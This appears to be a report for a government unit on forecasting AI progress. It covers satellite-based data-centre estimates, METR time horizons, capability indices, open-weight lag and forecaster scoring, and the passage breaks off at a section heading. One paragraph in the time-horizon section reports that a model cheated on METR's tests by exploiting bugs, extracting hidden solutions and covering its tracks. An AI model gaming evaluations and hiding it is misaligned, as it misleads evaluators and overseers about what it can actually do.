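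Epoch AI dates each stage of construction from a series of images. Free pictures from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites arrive roughly every three days, clouds permitting, and are sharp enough to show cleared land and new roofs. Counting fans requires sharper pictures, which Epoch AI buys. It assumes that a building will start working 150 days after its roof is finished, or later if the cooling or power equipment is still missing.

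Epoch has published its method, but repeating it takes practice. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images.

### How accurate the estimates are

Epoch expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. Its estimates of cooling capacity were nearly perfect in the two cases where it obtained the true figure. Where it had another figure for comparison, such as the number of chips, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. These results somewhat overstate the model's accuracy because Epoch adjusted it after seeing the figures. Sites that Epoch had never used to adjust the model would provide a fairer test.

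The worst known error came from misidentifying equipment. Epoch mistook the fans of air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for those of cooling towers, which need a different model, and estimated 1.5 GW. The researchers caught the mistake because the figure was so implausible for a building of that size, and might not have caught a smaller one.

Epoch also compares several kinds of evidence. For Stargate Abilene, the Texas site that Oracle runs for OpenAI, six sources put total power per building at between 139 and 190 MW, and Epoch settled on 147 MW. It estimates IT power for the whole site at 824 MW, or 103 MW for each of the eight buildings. Where's Your Ed At's *Where Are All the Data Centers*, a sceptical blog post about the building boom, gives the same IT figure per building, citing people with direct knowledge of Abilene. The match is some support for Epoch's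 estimate, though both figures may come from the same source.

Colossus 2, the Memphis data centre built by Elon Musk's xAI (now part of SpaceX), is a weaker test of outside measurement than it looks, because the figure Epoch AI published is in effect the company's own. Epoch's *Colossus 2* put the site at 946 MW of IT power from June 2026. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its share sale, describes three batches of chips using about 210, 220 and over 400 MW, or some 830 MW in total. Multiplying that by 1.14, Epoch's allowance for networking and storage, gives 946 MW. Epoch's independent estimates were a little lower, at about 850 MW from the cooling equipment and 900 MW from the power supply, so they support the company's figure to within about 10%.

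Outside evidence matters more when a company exaggerates. In January 2026, Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that Epoch had published a satellite image showing only about 350 MW of cooling. In its timeline, Epoch now puts the site's IT power for that month at 239 MW.

Construction has run later than Epoch AI forecast. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) predicted when five sites would reach 1 GW of total power. The last column below applies Epoch's standard overheads to its later estimates, including its dated record of each site.

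| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, New Carlisle | January 2026 | Reached by about late March |
| xAI, Colossus 2 | February 2026 | Reached between April and mid-June |
| Microsoft, Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026, borderline | Not reached by late November |
| Meta, Prometheus | May 2026 | Not reached by late November |
| Oracle, Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | Reached between late May and late November |

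Four of the five sites were late, and Abilene may have been too. Some of the apparent delay could come from Epoch revising its estimates rather than from slow building. Epoch projected size more accurately. It expected Colossus 2 to have 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and by late November it put the site at 1.475 million. A monitoring unit that uses these projections should probably trust the sizes and add a few months to the dates.

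The cost estimates deserve less trust. Epoch assumes that construction, excluding chips and networks, costs $12 million per megawatt everywhere. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* reports that a draft of the prospectus gave a figure of $2.7 million per megawatt for the first two clusters at Colossus 2. SpaceX later deleted that figure, and it may leave out costs that Epoch counts, but a gap this large still casts doubt on Epoch's assumption.

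### What Colossus 2 could train

With a few more assumptions, an estimate of power can be used to estimate the largest model a developer could train. SpaceX's prospectus implies about 1.9 kilowatts per chip, so 946 MW would power about 500,000 chips. This is slightly too high because the 1.9 kilowatts cover only the servers, while the 946 MW also include networking and storage. Allowing for those lowers the estimate to about 440,000, which matches the total of the figures in the prospectus.

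| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 440,000 | SpaceX's prospectus, consistent with Epoch's images |
| Maximum speed per chip | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | Half of Epoch's eight-bit figure, for 16-bit arithmetic |
| Share of that speed achieved | 35% | Assumed, since chips spend time waiting for data and for each other |
| Length of run | 100 days | Assumed |
| Share of site used | All of it | Assumed, and certainly generous |

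A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so multiplying the figures together gives about 3.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The cruder count of 500,000 chips would give 3.8 × 10²⁷. Epoch estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Colossus 2 could therefore support a training run about seven times as large, or eight times with the cruder count. Such a run would pass California's reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in about three days.

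The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Largest run, in FLOP | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 × 10²⁷ | 7 times |
| 500,000 chips | 3.8 × 10²⁷ | 8 times |
| Epoch's late-November capacity (1,246 MW) | 4.4 × 10²⁷ | 9 times |
| 25% of maximum speed | 2.4 × 10²⁷ | 5 times |
| 45% of maximum speed | 4.3 × 10²⁷ | 9 times |
| 60 days | 2.0 × 10²⁷ | 4 times |
| 180 days | 6.0 × 10²⁷ | 12 times |
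| Eight-bit arithmetic, still at 35% | 6.7 × 10²⁷ | 13 times |
| Half the site | 1.7 × 10²⁷ | 3 times |

The estimate depends less on the site's power, which takes the most work to measure, than on how the company uses its chips. Epoch thinks most frontier training runs use eight-bit arithmetic, which would double the estimate if the chips stayed as busy. But if xAI used half the site for 60 days at 25% of maximum speed, the run would total 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, not much more than Grok 4's training run. A unit should give its minister a range and say which assumptions are guesses.

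The compute that developers use for frontier models grows about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. At that pace, a model trained with seven times Grok 4's compute would arrive about 14 months after Grok 4, in September 2026. A 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP run at Colossus 2 would be about that size and roughly on trend, so it would not by itself be grounds for warning of a capability jump.

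### How many months of warning construction gives

Workers began clearing land for xAI's Colossus 2 at the end of February 2025. The first chips were running by mid-October, almost eight months later. The site reached 946 MW fifteen and a half months after clearing began, and a 100-day training run on the whole site would have finished at about 19 months. Most builders take longer than xAI, which started with an existing building. Epoch put the time from the start of construction to 1 GW at 12 to 43 months across the sites it tracked.

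A unit that notices a site only once the roof is on has less time. Fitting out usually takes 150 days, according to Epoch, and 100 days of training would bring the total to about eight months before a new model exists. Post-training and testing would normally add some weeks or months before its release.

Relying on Epoch's database uses up part of this time. When Epoch updated its page on Colossus 2 in August 2026, the newest satellite image was seven weeks old. The database still listed the site at 946 MW in late November, when Epoch ranked it behind Amazon's New Carlisle. Within days the figure rose to 1,246 MW. A unit could do its own monthly check of free Sentinel-2 images of the ten or so most important sites.

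Tracking construction also helps to show when a large increase in computing power is unlikely. Epoch's June projections had no site much larger than Colossus 2 until October 2027, when Google's Goodnight site in Texas was due to reach 2 million H100-equivalents. A site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, was due to reach 3.5 million in November 2027, and Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana 3.7 million in January 2028. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* describes this as a return to trend. Given Epoch's record on dates, spring or summer 2028 is a safer guess for Cedar Rapids and Hyperion.

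A developer can get computing power much faster by renting it than by building data centres. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, an older xAI site with 276,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. It also rented part of Colossus 2. Under the terms in SpaceX's prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with capacity building up during May and June 2026. Either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice. Satellite images of the buildings could not have shown in advance that Anthropic would gain this much computing power in about two months.

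### What the buildings don't reveal

Epoch's data often don't identify a site's user. Its June table listed no owner or user for Cedar Rapids, one of the largest sites in development. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* marks Google DeepMind's use of that site as "speculative", even though its cooling estimate there is almost exact. Users can also change during construction. OpenAI pulled out of an expansion at Abilene, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, and Epoch's table now lists Microsoft as the user.

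Even when a data centre's users are known, each may use the chips for several things. Colossus 2 serves SpaceX, Anthropic and Cursor, a maker of coding software. According to the prospectus, SpaceX was training Grok 5 there while renting out capacity. Each company can divide its share between a large training run, thousands of small experiments and answering customers' questions, and a satellite picture looks the same in every case. Hourly electricity use might help, since a training run, unlike customer use, doesn't slow down at night, but that data belongs to the company and its power supplier.

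Training isn't necessarily limited to one site. Google is known for training models across several data centres (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025, *xAI's Colossus 2*), so a unit tracking Google should look at all the company's data centres in a region, not only the largest.

Improvements in algorithms add far more uncertainty than measurements of the buildings do. The estimates Barnett cites range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, probably in part because they count different things. An estimate limited to pretraining should be lower than one that includes better data and reinforcement learning. After one year of such progress, a training run seven times the size of Grok 4's would be equivalent to roughly 20 to 400 Grok 4 runs using the old methods. Measuring the cooling at Memphis more precisely would hardly narrow that range.

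GPT-5 shows how training compute can mislead a forecaster. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and the clearly more capable GPT-5 in August. It didn't publish the training compute of either model, but Epoch's researchers think GPT-5 probably took less. OpenAI seems to have gained more from extra reinforcement learning on a smaller model than it would have from another huge pretraining run. A unit that judged models by the size of their training runs would have expected GPT-5 to be weaker.

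Computing power is still a useful indicator. OpenAI needed a lot of it to find out which methods worked, and more to serve GPT-5 to its customers. A developer's total computing power is therefore probably a better guide to its progress than the largest training run it could fit into one building. The total is also easier to estimate, because the unit doesn't have to guess how the developer divides it.

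### Money, chips, jobs and papers

Capital spending is the earliest of the other signals, since companies set budgets before they clear land. SpaceX's AI business made $7.7 billion of capital expenditures in the first quarter of 2026, compared with $12.7 billion in all of 2025. Company accounts can also show signs of a slowdown. A June analysis in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* found that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter. Further growth would then depend more on lenders. These figures help in judging the pace of the whole industry a year or two ahead, but they rarely show which developer will benefit.

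Revenue is a poor early warning because customers pay for capabilities that already exist, but it helps show what a developer can afford. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX costs $15 billion a year, so Anthropic must expect to earn or raise at least that much. Revenue is also an input to forecasting models such as AI 2027. Some published figures include other businesses. SpaceX's AI revenue of $818 million in the first quarter includes the social network X, so it doesn't reliably measure demand for Grok.

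Chip shipments give the best estimate of the world's total computing power. By January 2026, Epoch's count of chip sales had passed 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The count relies on financial reports and analysts' estimates, and gives perhaps three months' notice before the chips start running. Because it includes chips wherever they are, it also shows how much the satellite survey is missing, though it is much less useful for locating them.

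Job advertisements cost almost nothing to follow. A developer that starts hiring people to negotiate power contracts, or to test models for biological risks, reveals something about its plans. But companies advertise posts they never fill, and recruit their best researchers privately. A cluster of similar advertisements is therefore a reason to question the developer, but is too weak as evidence to support a forecast.

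A sudden stop in publications on a subject can be a sign of secret work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. This method is harder to use on AI companies, because most of them have published little about their best methods since 2023, so one more missing paper hardly stands out. It could still work for a narrow subject on which a developer's researchers used to publish regularly. If a whole team stops publishing at once and its members haven't left the company, the unit should ask what they are working on.

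## METR's time horizons: forecasting by extending a trend

The simplest way to forecast AI progress is to measure what successive models can do and extend the trend. Time horizons suit this well because they have no maximum, unlike benchmark scores, which stop at 100%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In the nine months after their paper, horizons grew about sixfold, according to METR (2026). Extending the original trend would have correctly predicted growth but greatly underestimated its speed, since doubling every seven months gives a factor of only 2.4 over nine months.

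### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and computer security. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. According to Kwa and colleagues, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours. Software scores every task.

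METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and times them. For the original paper, these professionals made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average that is less affected by one very slow attempt. If nobody finished a task, or METR never timed anyone on it, a researcher estimates the length.

Each model then tries each task several times, usually six to eight, and either passes or fails. METR fits a curve to the results:

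P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

P is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a human time t. METR picks the h and β that best match the model's record. When t equals h, the chance is exactly 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Solving the equation for P = 80% gives the 80% horizon:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Claude Opus 4.6, for example, has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies a slope of about 0.6. With that slope, the curve predicts a 93% chance of success on a ten-minute task and a 30% chance on a 48-hour task.

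Some tasks belong to families of near-copies, so METR gives each member of a large family less weight. To see how much chance affects the result, it resamples families, tasks and attempts from its data thousands of times and refits the curve each time. It then fits a straight line to the logarithms of frontier models' horizons against the models' release dates. A steady doubling time appears as a straight line on this scale.

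### From GPT-4 to Mythos Preview

The first five rows below come from the estimates that METR (2026) published in January with the new suite.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
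| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |

These five rows predate a correction that METR made on 3 March 2026. Until then, its program had penalised steep slopes, which slightly flattened every curve. That raised the 50% horizons of strong models, lowered those of weak ones and lowered all 80% horizons. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from about 14.5 hours to 12, and that the doubling time since 2023 is now about 129 days. It had been 131 in January, so the correction hardly affected the trend.

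METR changed the measure in November with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays MIT Technology Review, says the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgement.

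### A forecast from Opus 4.6

Suppose a unit wants to forecast when models will reach time horizons of 40 hours (a working week) and 167 hours (a working month). Kwa and colleagues chose a month as their milestone partly because new employees begin to produce economic value at about that point. The waiting time is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings needed. Starting from Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours, that number is log₂(target ÷ 12 hours), which gives 1.74 doublings for 40 hours and 3.80 for 167 hours.

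| Doubling time | Period it reflects | 40 hours | 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Since 2024 | July 2026 | January 2027 |
| 4 months | Roughly since 2023 | September 2026 | May 2027 |
| 196 days | Since 2019 | January 2027 | February 2028 |

The dates for a working month (167 hours) are 13 months apart solely because the fits go back to different starting points. The statistical uncertainty within one period makes less difference. METR's January interval for the doubling time since 2023 was 107 to 161 days, which would put the 167-hour horizon between March and October 2027, a spread of less than seven months. The March correction matters even less, since starting from 14.5 hours instead of 12 would bring each date forward by three to eight weeks.

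The worst statistical problem is the starting point, because a single model's measured horizon is so uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) cites an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 and quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." A unit should therefore start its forecast from a line fitted through several models rather than from one model's horizon. This won't remove errors the models share, since a suite with unusually easy tasks would raise all their horizons together. But such errors mostly cancel out of the slope, which is why Kwa and colleagues trust the trend more than any single horizon.

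Choosing which period to fit the trend to takes judgement about what drives progress. A unit that expects developers to keep gaining from reinforcement learning, as they have since 2024, has a reason to fit only the models released since then. But that fit uses few models and depends more on which tasks are in the suite. When METR replaced its suite, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days, while the doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR kept the old estimates for the earliest models.

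Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, gives another reason to doubt the fast trend. He found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models moved through this easier range between GPT-4 and early 2025, which must have made growth look faster in fits that start in 2023 or 2024.

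It can't explain all of the faster growth, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past the easy stretch, with a time horizon of one hour, and Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours just under a year later. The horizon therefore doubled every 97 days, or every 57 to 149 days given the interval for Opus 4.6. Even doubling every 149 days is much faster than the 196-day trend. A unit should probably use the 196-day trend as its slow case and base its central forecast on a doubling time of about four months.

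The next model METR measured, Mythos Preview, could not show which of the three doubling times was right. For early April 2026, they predicted horizons of 15, 17 and 19 hours, and METR's estimate was at least 16 hours, with an interval that included all three. By 20 November, the predictions were 33, 62 and 113 hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that the best available models could do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. If that is a 50% horizon, progress since February has been closest to the slow case. However, Todd calculated the estimate from Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, so it is weaker evidence than a direct measurement.

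### When the tasks run out

By February 2026, METR (2026) was already calling the new suite "nearly saturated". The suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed humans on only five of them. It estimated the lengths of the rest, and by its own analysis 80% of these estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The lengths of the longest tasks are probably overestimated, since a task is more likely to be near the top of the list if somebody guessed too high. METR (2026) thinks correcting for this could lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but can't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

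So little constrains the long end of the curve that results on short tasks can have odd effects. METR took the results for Opus 4.6 and changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. The 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, even though the hypothetical model was strictly better than the real one. A few failures on these short tasks had made the original curve shallower, so it stayed above 50% for longer. METR also tried several other reasonable curves, and some lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

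A handful of tasks can change the estimate as much as the choice of curve. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to just over 7. Most of the drop came from five machine-learning problems where the model had done extremely well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised the answers, so it may simply be good at that kind of problem.

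Cheating has done more damage than any of these. During METR's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to cover its tracks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR put its horizon at 11.3 hours or more than 270, depending on how it handled the runs in which the model cheated, and considered neither figure reliable. The figures are 4.6 doublings apart, or about a year and a half of progress at a doubling every four months. The problem isn't confined to one model. Metavert reports that METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

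Outsiders who rerun METR's analysis have mostly found the trend more robust than the horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and for failed human attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a large systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time could also be biased if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, because those tasks would look shorter than if the people who timed the easy ones had done them. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls the human sample exceedingly small and biased, and thinks the graph supports almost no conclusion about how soon AI could transform the economy.

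METR has also tried a measure that doesn't depend on ever longer tasks. This "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI and a human achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first test, in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had been optimising since 2024. METR estimated that human work cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, and the best model, Opus 4.8, made the training about 1.5% faster. Measuring in money is useful to a government that wants to know when AI will be cheaper than staff, but results from a single project can't support a general forecast.

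### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and an automatic check. Most jobs don't, and they require knowledge that a newcomer lacks. Kwa and colleagues measured the effect of that knowledge on some of METR's own software problems. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the people who maintained the code, and the models' success rates fitted the contractors' times. So a 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a capable newcomer 12 hours, which an employee who knows the system could finish in as little as 40 minutes.

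Time horizons also vary by field. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all paid work to differ by several orders of magnitude. In the November tests, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also fell short of humans at grading philosophical arguments.

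OpenAI's figures on its own research staff give the best view so far of how models perform on real work. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, gives the success rates of OpenAI's agents on tasks that would take a person 2–4 hours and 4–8 hours. From March to the autumn, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on the shorter tasks and from 13% to 35% on the longer ones.

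METR's formula can turn these percentages into rough horizons if we treat each band as a single task of middling length (2.8 and 5.7 hours). The 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in the autumn, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. Two bands are very little data for fitting a curve, and the 80% horizons are far shorter than the tasks in either band. But Naam, working from more of OpenAI's data, also gets 16 minutes for the autumn after adjusting for vague requests and faulty tools. He gets nine minutes for Google.

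Naam compares these with 80% horizons predicted from benchmark scores, which are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. He concludes that the famous charts are wrong about real work and that the gap is growing. He is right about the size of the gap, although the difference between strangers and insiders could explain much of it. His claim that it is growing is weaker, because horizons on real work seem to be growing slowly at 80% success but nearly as fast as the benchmark's at 50%. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. If those tasks were harder, the figures understate the progress.

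Results also vary a lot with the type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run its models. A unit that advises on jobs or public services should therefore ask for results on the relevant type of work before it quotes a time horizon.

### How often a model has to succeed

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a graph of 50% success does not measure dependable performance. The horizons are far shorter at 80% success. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% on the old suite, and 27 minutes at 80%. Even 80% is poor for most purposes, because a process with ten consecutive steps that each work 80% of the time finishes only about one time in nine.

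METR doesn't report time horizons at 99% success, because it would need many more very short tasks and one broken task could spoil the result. Its formula gives Opus 4.6 a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds. The same formula would give Mythos Preview almost ten minutes, based on a 50% horizon of 16 hours and Naam's figure of 4 hours for the 80% horizon. A thirtyfold gain within two months is not believable, so the formula is unreliable that far from the data.

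The success rate that matters depends on who is using the model. A hospital needs far more than 80%, while a criminal who can try again may accept much less than 50%. But repeated attempts help less than they would if the outcome of each were independent. According to METR, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks close to its time horizon and failed every time on another third, so a second attempt could have helped only on the rest.

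### Two other trends

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the most useful complement to time horizons, because it still works when one set of tasks becomes too easy. Epoch AI assigns each model a single level of ability and each benchmark a difficulty, choosing the values that best reproduce all the known scores. Models can therefore be compared even if they weren't all tested on the same benchmarks, and harder benchmarks can still distinguish between models that score near the maximum on older ones. The disadvantage is that a score on the index can be interpreted only by comparing it with other scores.

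Naam passes on a rule of thumb that, among the models METR had measured, each five-point rise in the index went with a doubling of the 80% horizon. Epoch's trend since late 2024 is 14 points a year, which would double the horizon every 4.3 months. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian report on its agents, which implies a doubling every 3.7 months. Both are close to the four-month trend. A unit can use this rule when METR has not yet measured a model, but it has no reliable measurements to check the rule against for horizons beyond about 16 hours.

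AISI's cyber horizon applies the same idea to the length of computer-security tasks. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time from 8 months to 4.7, and that new models then exceeded both trends. Models would take 27 months to manage tasks ten times as long at the first rate, and 16 months at the second. A unit that had planned its defences around the first estimate would have had almost a year less to prepare than it expected. Forecasts of attack capability should therefore include a case in which progress is faster than the latest fitted trend.

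AISI's experience is also a reason not to rely on one general trend for every purpose. Mythos Preview looked unremarkable on METR's chart but alarming in AISI's cyber tests. The chart was based on too few long tasks to show a jump, and it mixes security with other kinds of programming. If a minister is mainly worried about attacks on hospitals, the cyber trend should come first.

### Telling a jump from noise

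A unit can guard against false alarms by writing down its forecast before a model is released, including the range of results that would not surprise it. METR's horizons are often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. If horizons double every four months, a model would therefore have to be more than four months ahead of schedule to stand out. Opus 4.6 did not stand out, because the trends predicted 7 to 9 hours for a model released on its date, and METR's interval for it starts at 5 hours.

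New benchmarks are especially hard to interpret. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out, and humans can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported a best score of 0.5% around its release in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63% in September, but the benchmark had no earlier trend to compare this rise with. Benchmark designers often choose problems that current models fail, so scores start near zero and rise fast once models have the missing skill. Over the same months, OpenAI's version of the broader index rose at close to its usual pace.

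The foundation also tested GPT-6 Astra with a different harness, the software that passes a model its tasks and manages its tools and memory. This harness used memory features designed by OpenAI, and the model scored 99.9%. The change of harness added 37 percentage points, more than the rise from July to September. The score from the common harness is the one to use for comparing models, while the higher score is a better guide to what a determined user could achieve. A monitoring unit should not switch between them on the same chart.

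Harnesses affect time horizons too, though less. When METR moved to new testing software, it ran the same tasks on the old and new systems. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. METR could establish a real difference in success rates only for o3 and the older GPT-4o, both of which did better on the old system. Sonnet's change, though larger, may have been due to chance.

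The unit can then check whether other measures moved at the same time. When Mythos Preview arrived, Epoch's index jumped well above its trend, and AISI's cyber results also stood out. METR's chart could neither confirm nor rule out a jump. Marcus replies that Mythos was not far off the long-run trend on Epoch's index. Both can be true, because a model can be a big step up from its predecessor and still lie fairly near a line fitted through several years. The size of that step matters more for a warning than the distance from the long-run line.

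Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone who looks only at public models could see a single step at Mythos and no lasting change in the trend. He thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule this reading out. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports a METR finding from inside Anthropic that the company's own index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval excludes 1, so ordinary noise is an unlikely explanation.

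The finding still warrants some caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and METR says progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. Readers also can't redo the calculation, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. A unit could reasonably tell its minister that Anthropic's progress has probably sped up, but wait for similar data from a second developer before saying the same of the industry.

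### When everyone will have it

For a country without a frontier developer, when a capability becomes freely available may matter more than when it first appears. A monitoring unit can estimate the date of free availability by adding the lag of open-weight models to the date the capability first appears. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. With the eight-month lag that the American testing centre found for DeepSeek V4, an open-weight model of similar general ability should appear around May 2027. With DeepSeek's own figure of three to six months, it should appear between December 2026 and March 2027.

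If time horizons double every four months, an eight-month lag is two doublings, so the best open-weight model should have about a quarter of the leading model's time horizon. With a doubling time of 89 days, it would have about 15%, and with 196 days, a little over 40%. The gap in ability can therefore widen when frontier progress speeds up, even if the lag stays at eight months.

The lag in computer security could be shorter or longer than the eight months measured on a mixture of benchmarks. A Chinese developer that concentrates on coding could close the gap sooner, and one that stops publishing its parameters could leave it open for years. The lag is also measured from a model's release, so it leaves out anything a company hasn't released. Such dates are best used for planning defences. If a frontier model can break into small, neglected networks today, a health ministry has perhaps eight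 months to fix its own before anyone with a rented server can run a comparable model without safeguards.

A unit can measure the lag itself at little cost. It should run a fixed set of unpublished tasks on each leading model at release and keep the scores. When a new open-weight model appears, the unit runs the same tasks with the same harness and finds the oldest frontier model with an equal score. The lag is the time between the two models' release dates. A separate set of cyber tasks would measure the lag for the capability the unit most needs to plan for. Since the companies will see the tasks, the unit should replace some of them each year.

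## Expert panels and prediction platforms: forecasting by judgement

A monitoring unit can use a fitted trend to estimate roughly how capable next year's models will be, but not to predict when a company will release one or whether the US government will allow it. Those questions require judgement, which it can get from expert panels, forecasting websites and now AI systems. The fullest record of what experts expect comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. So far, the panel's median expert has underestimated developers' progress on benchmarks.

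### How to score a forecaster

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock was puzzled that respected analysts disagreed so completely about the cold war, as Harford recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026). Tetlock collected checkable forecasts from a wide range of experts and waited to see which came true. The experts did no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts, a comparison repeated in the Arabic edition of Harford's article. Tetlock later found a small group of people who did much better, and called them superforecasters. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a 2015 paper by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

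The Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, allows such comparisons. Suppose three people forecast the same ten events, and five of the events happen.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% for all ten | 0.25 |
| B | 80% for five, of which four happen, and 20% for five, of which one happens | 0.16 |
| C | 95% and 5% for the same two groups | 0.18 |

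A and B are both calibrated, which means, for example, that events they call 80% likely happen 80% of the time. A's forecasts are still never useful, so calibration alone has little value. C sorts the events exactly as well as B but is overconfident, and its two mistakes hurt its score more than the extra confidence helps.

Ten questions are too few to show this reliably. If the events are independent, the unit would need about 30 questions before B's lead over A was twice its margin of error, and over 100 to separate B from C. AI questions are rarely independent, because a single surprising model can settle several at once, so the unit would need more questions than this. A unit that scores its own forecasts should therefore ask many short-term questions and draw few conclusions from its first year of scores.

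### Who sits on LEAP and what it asks

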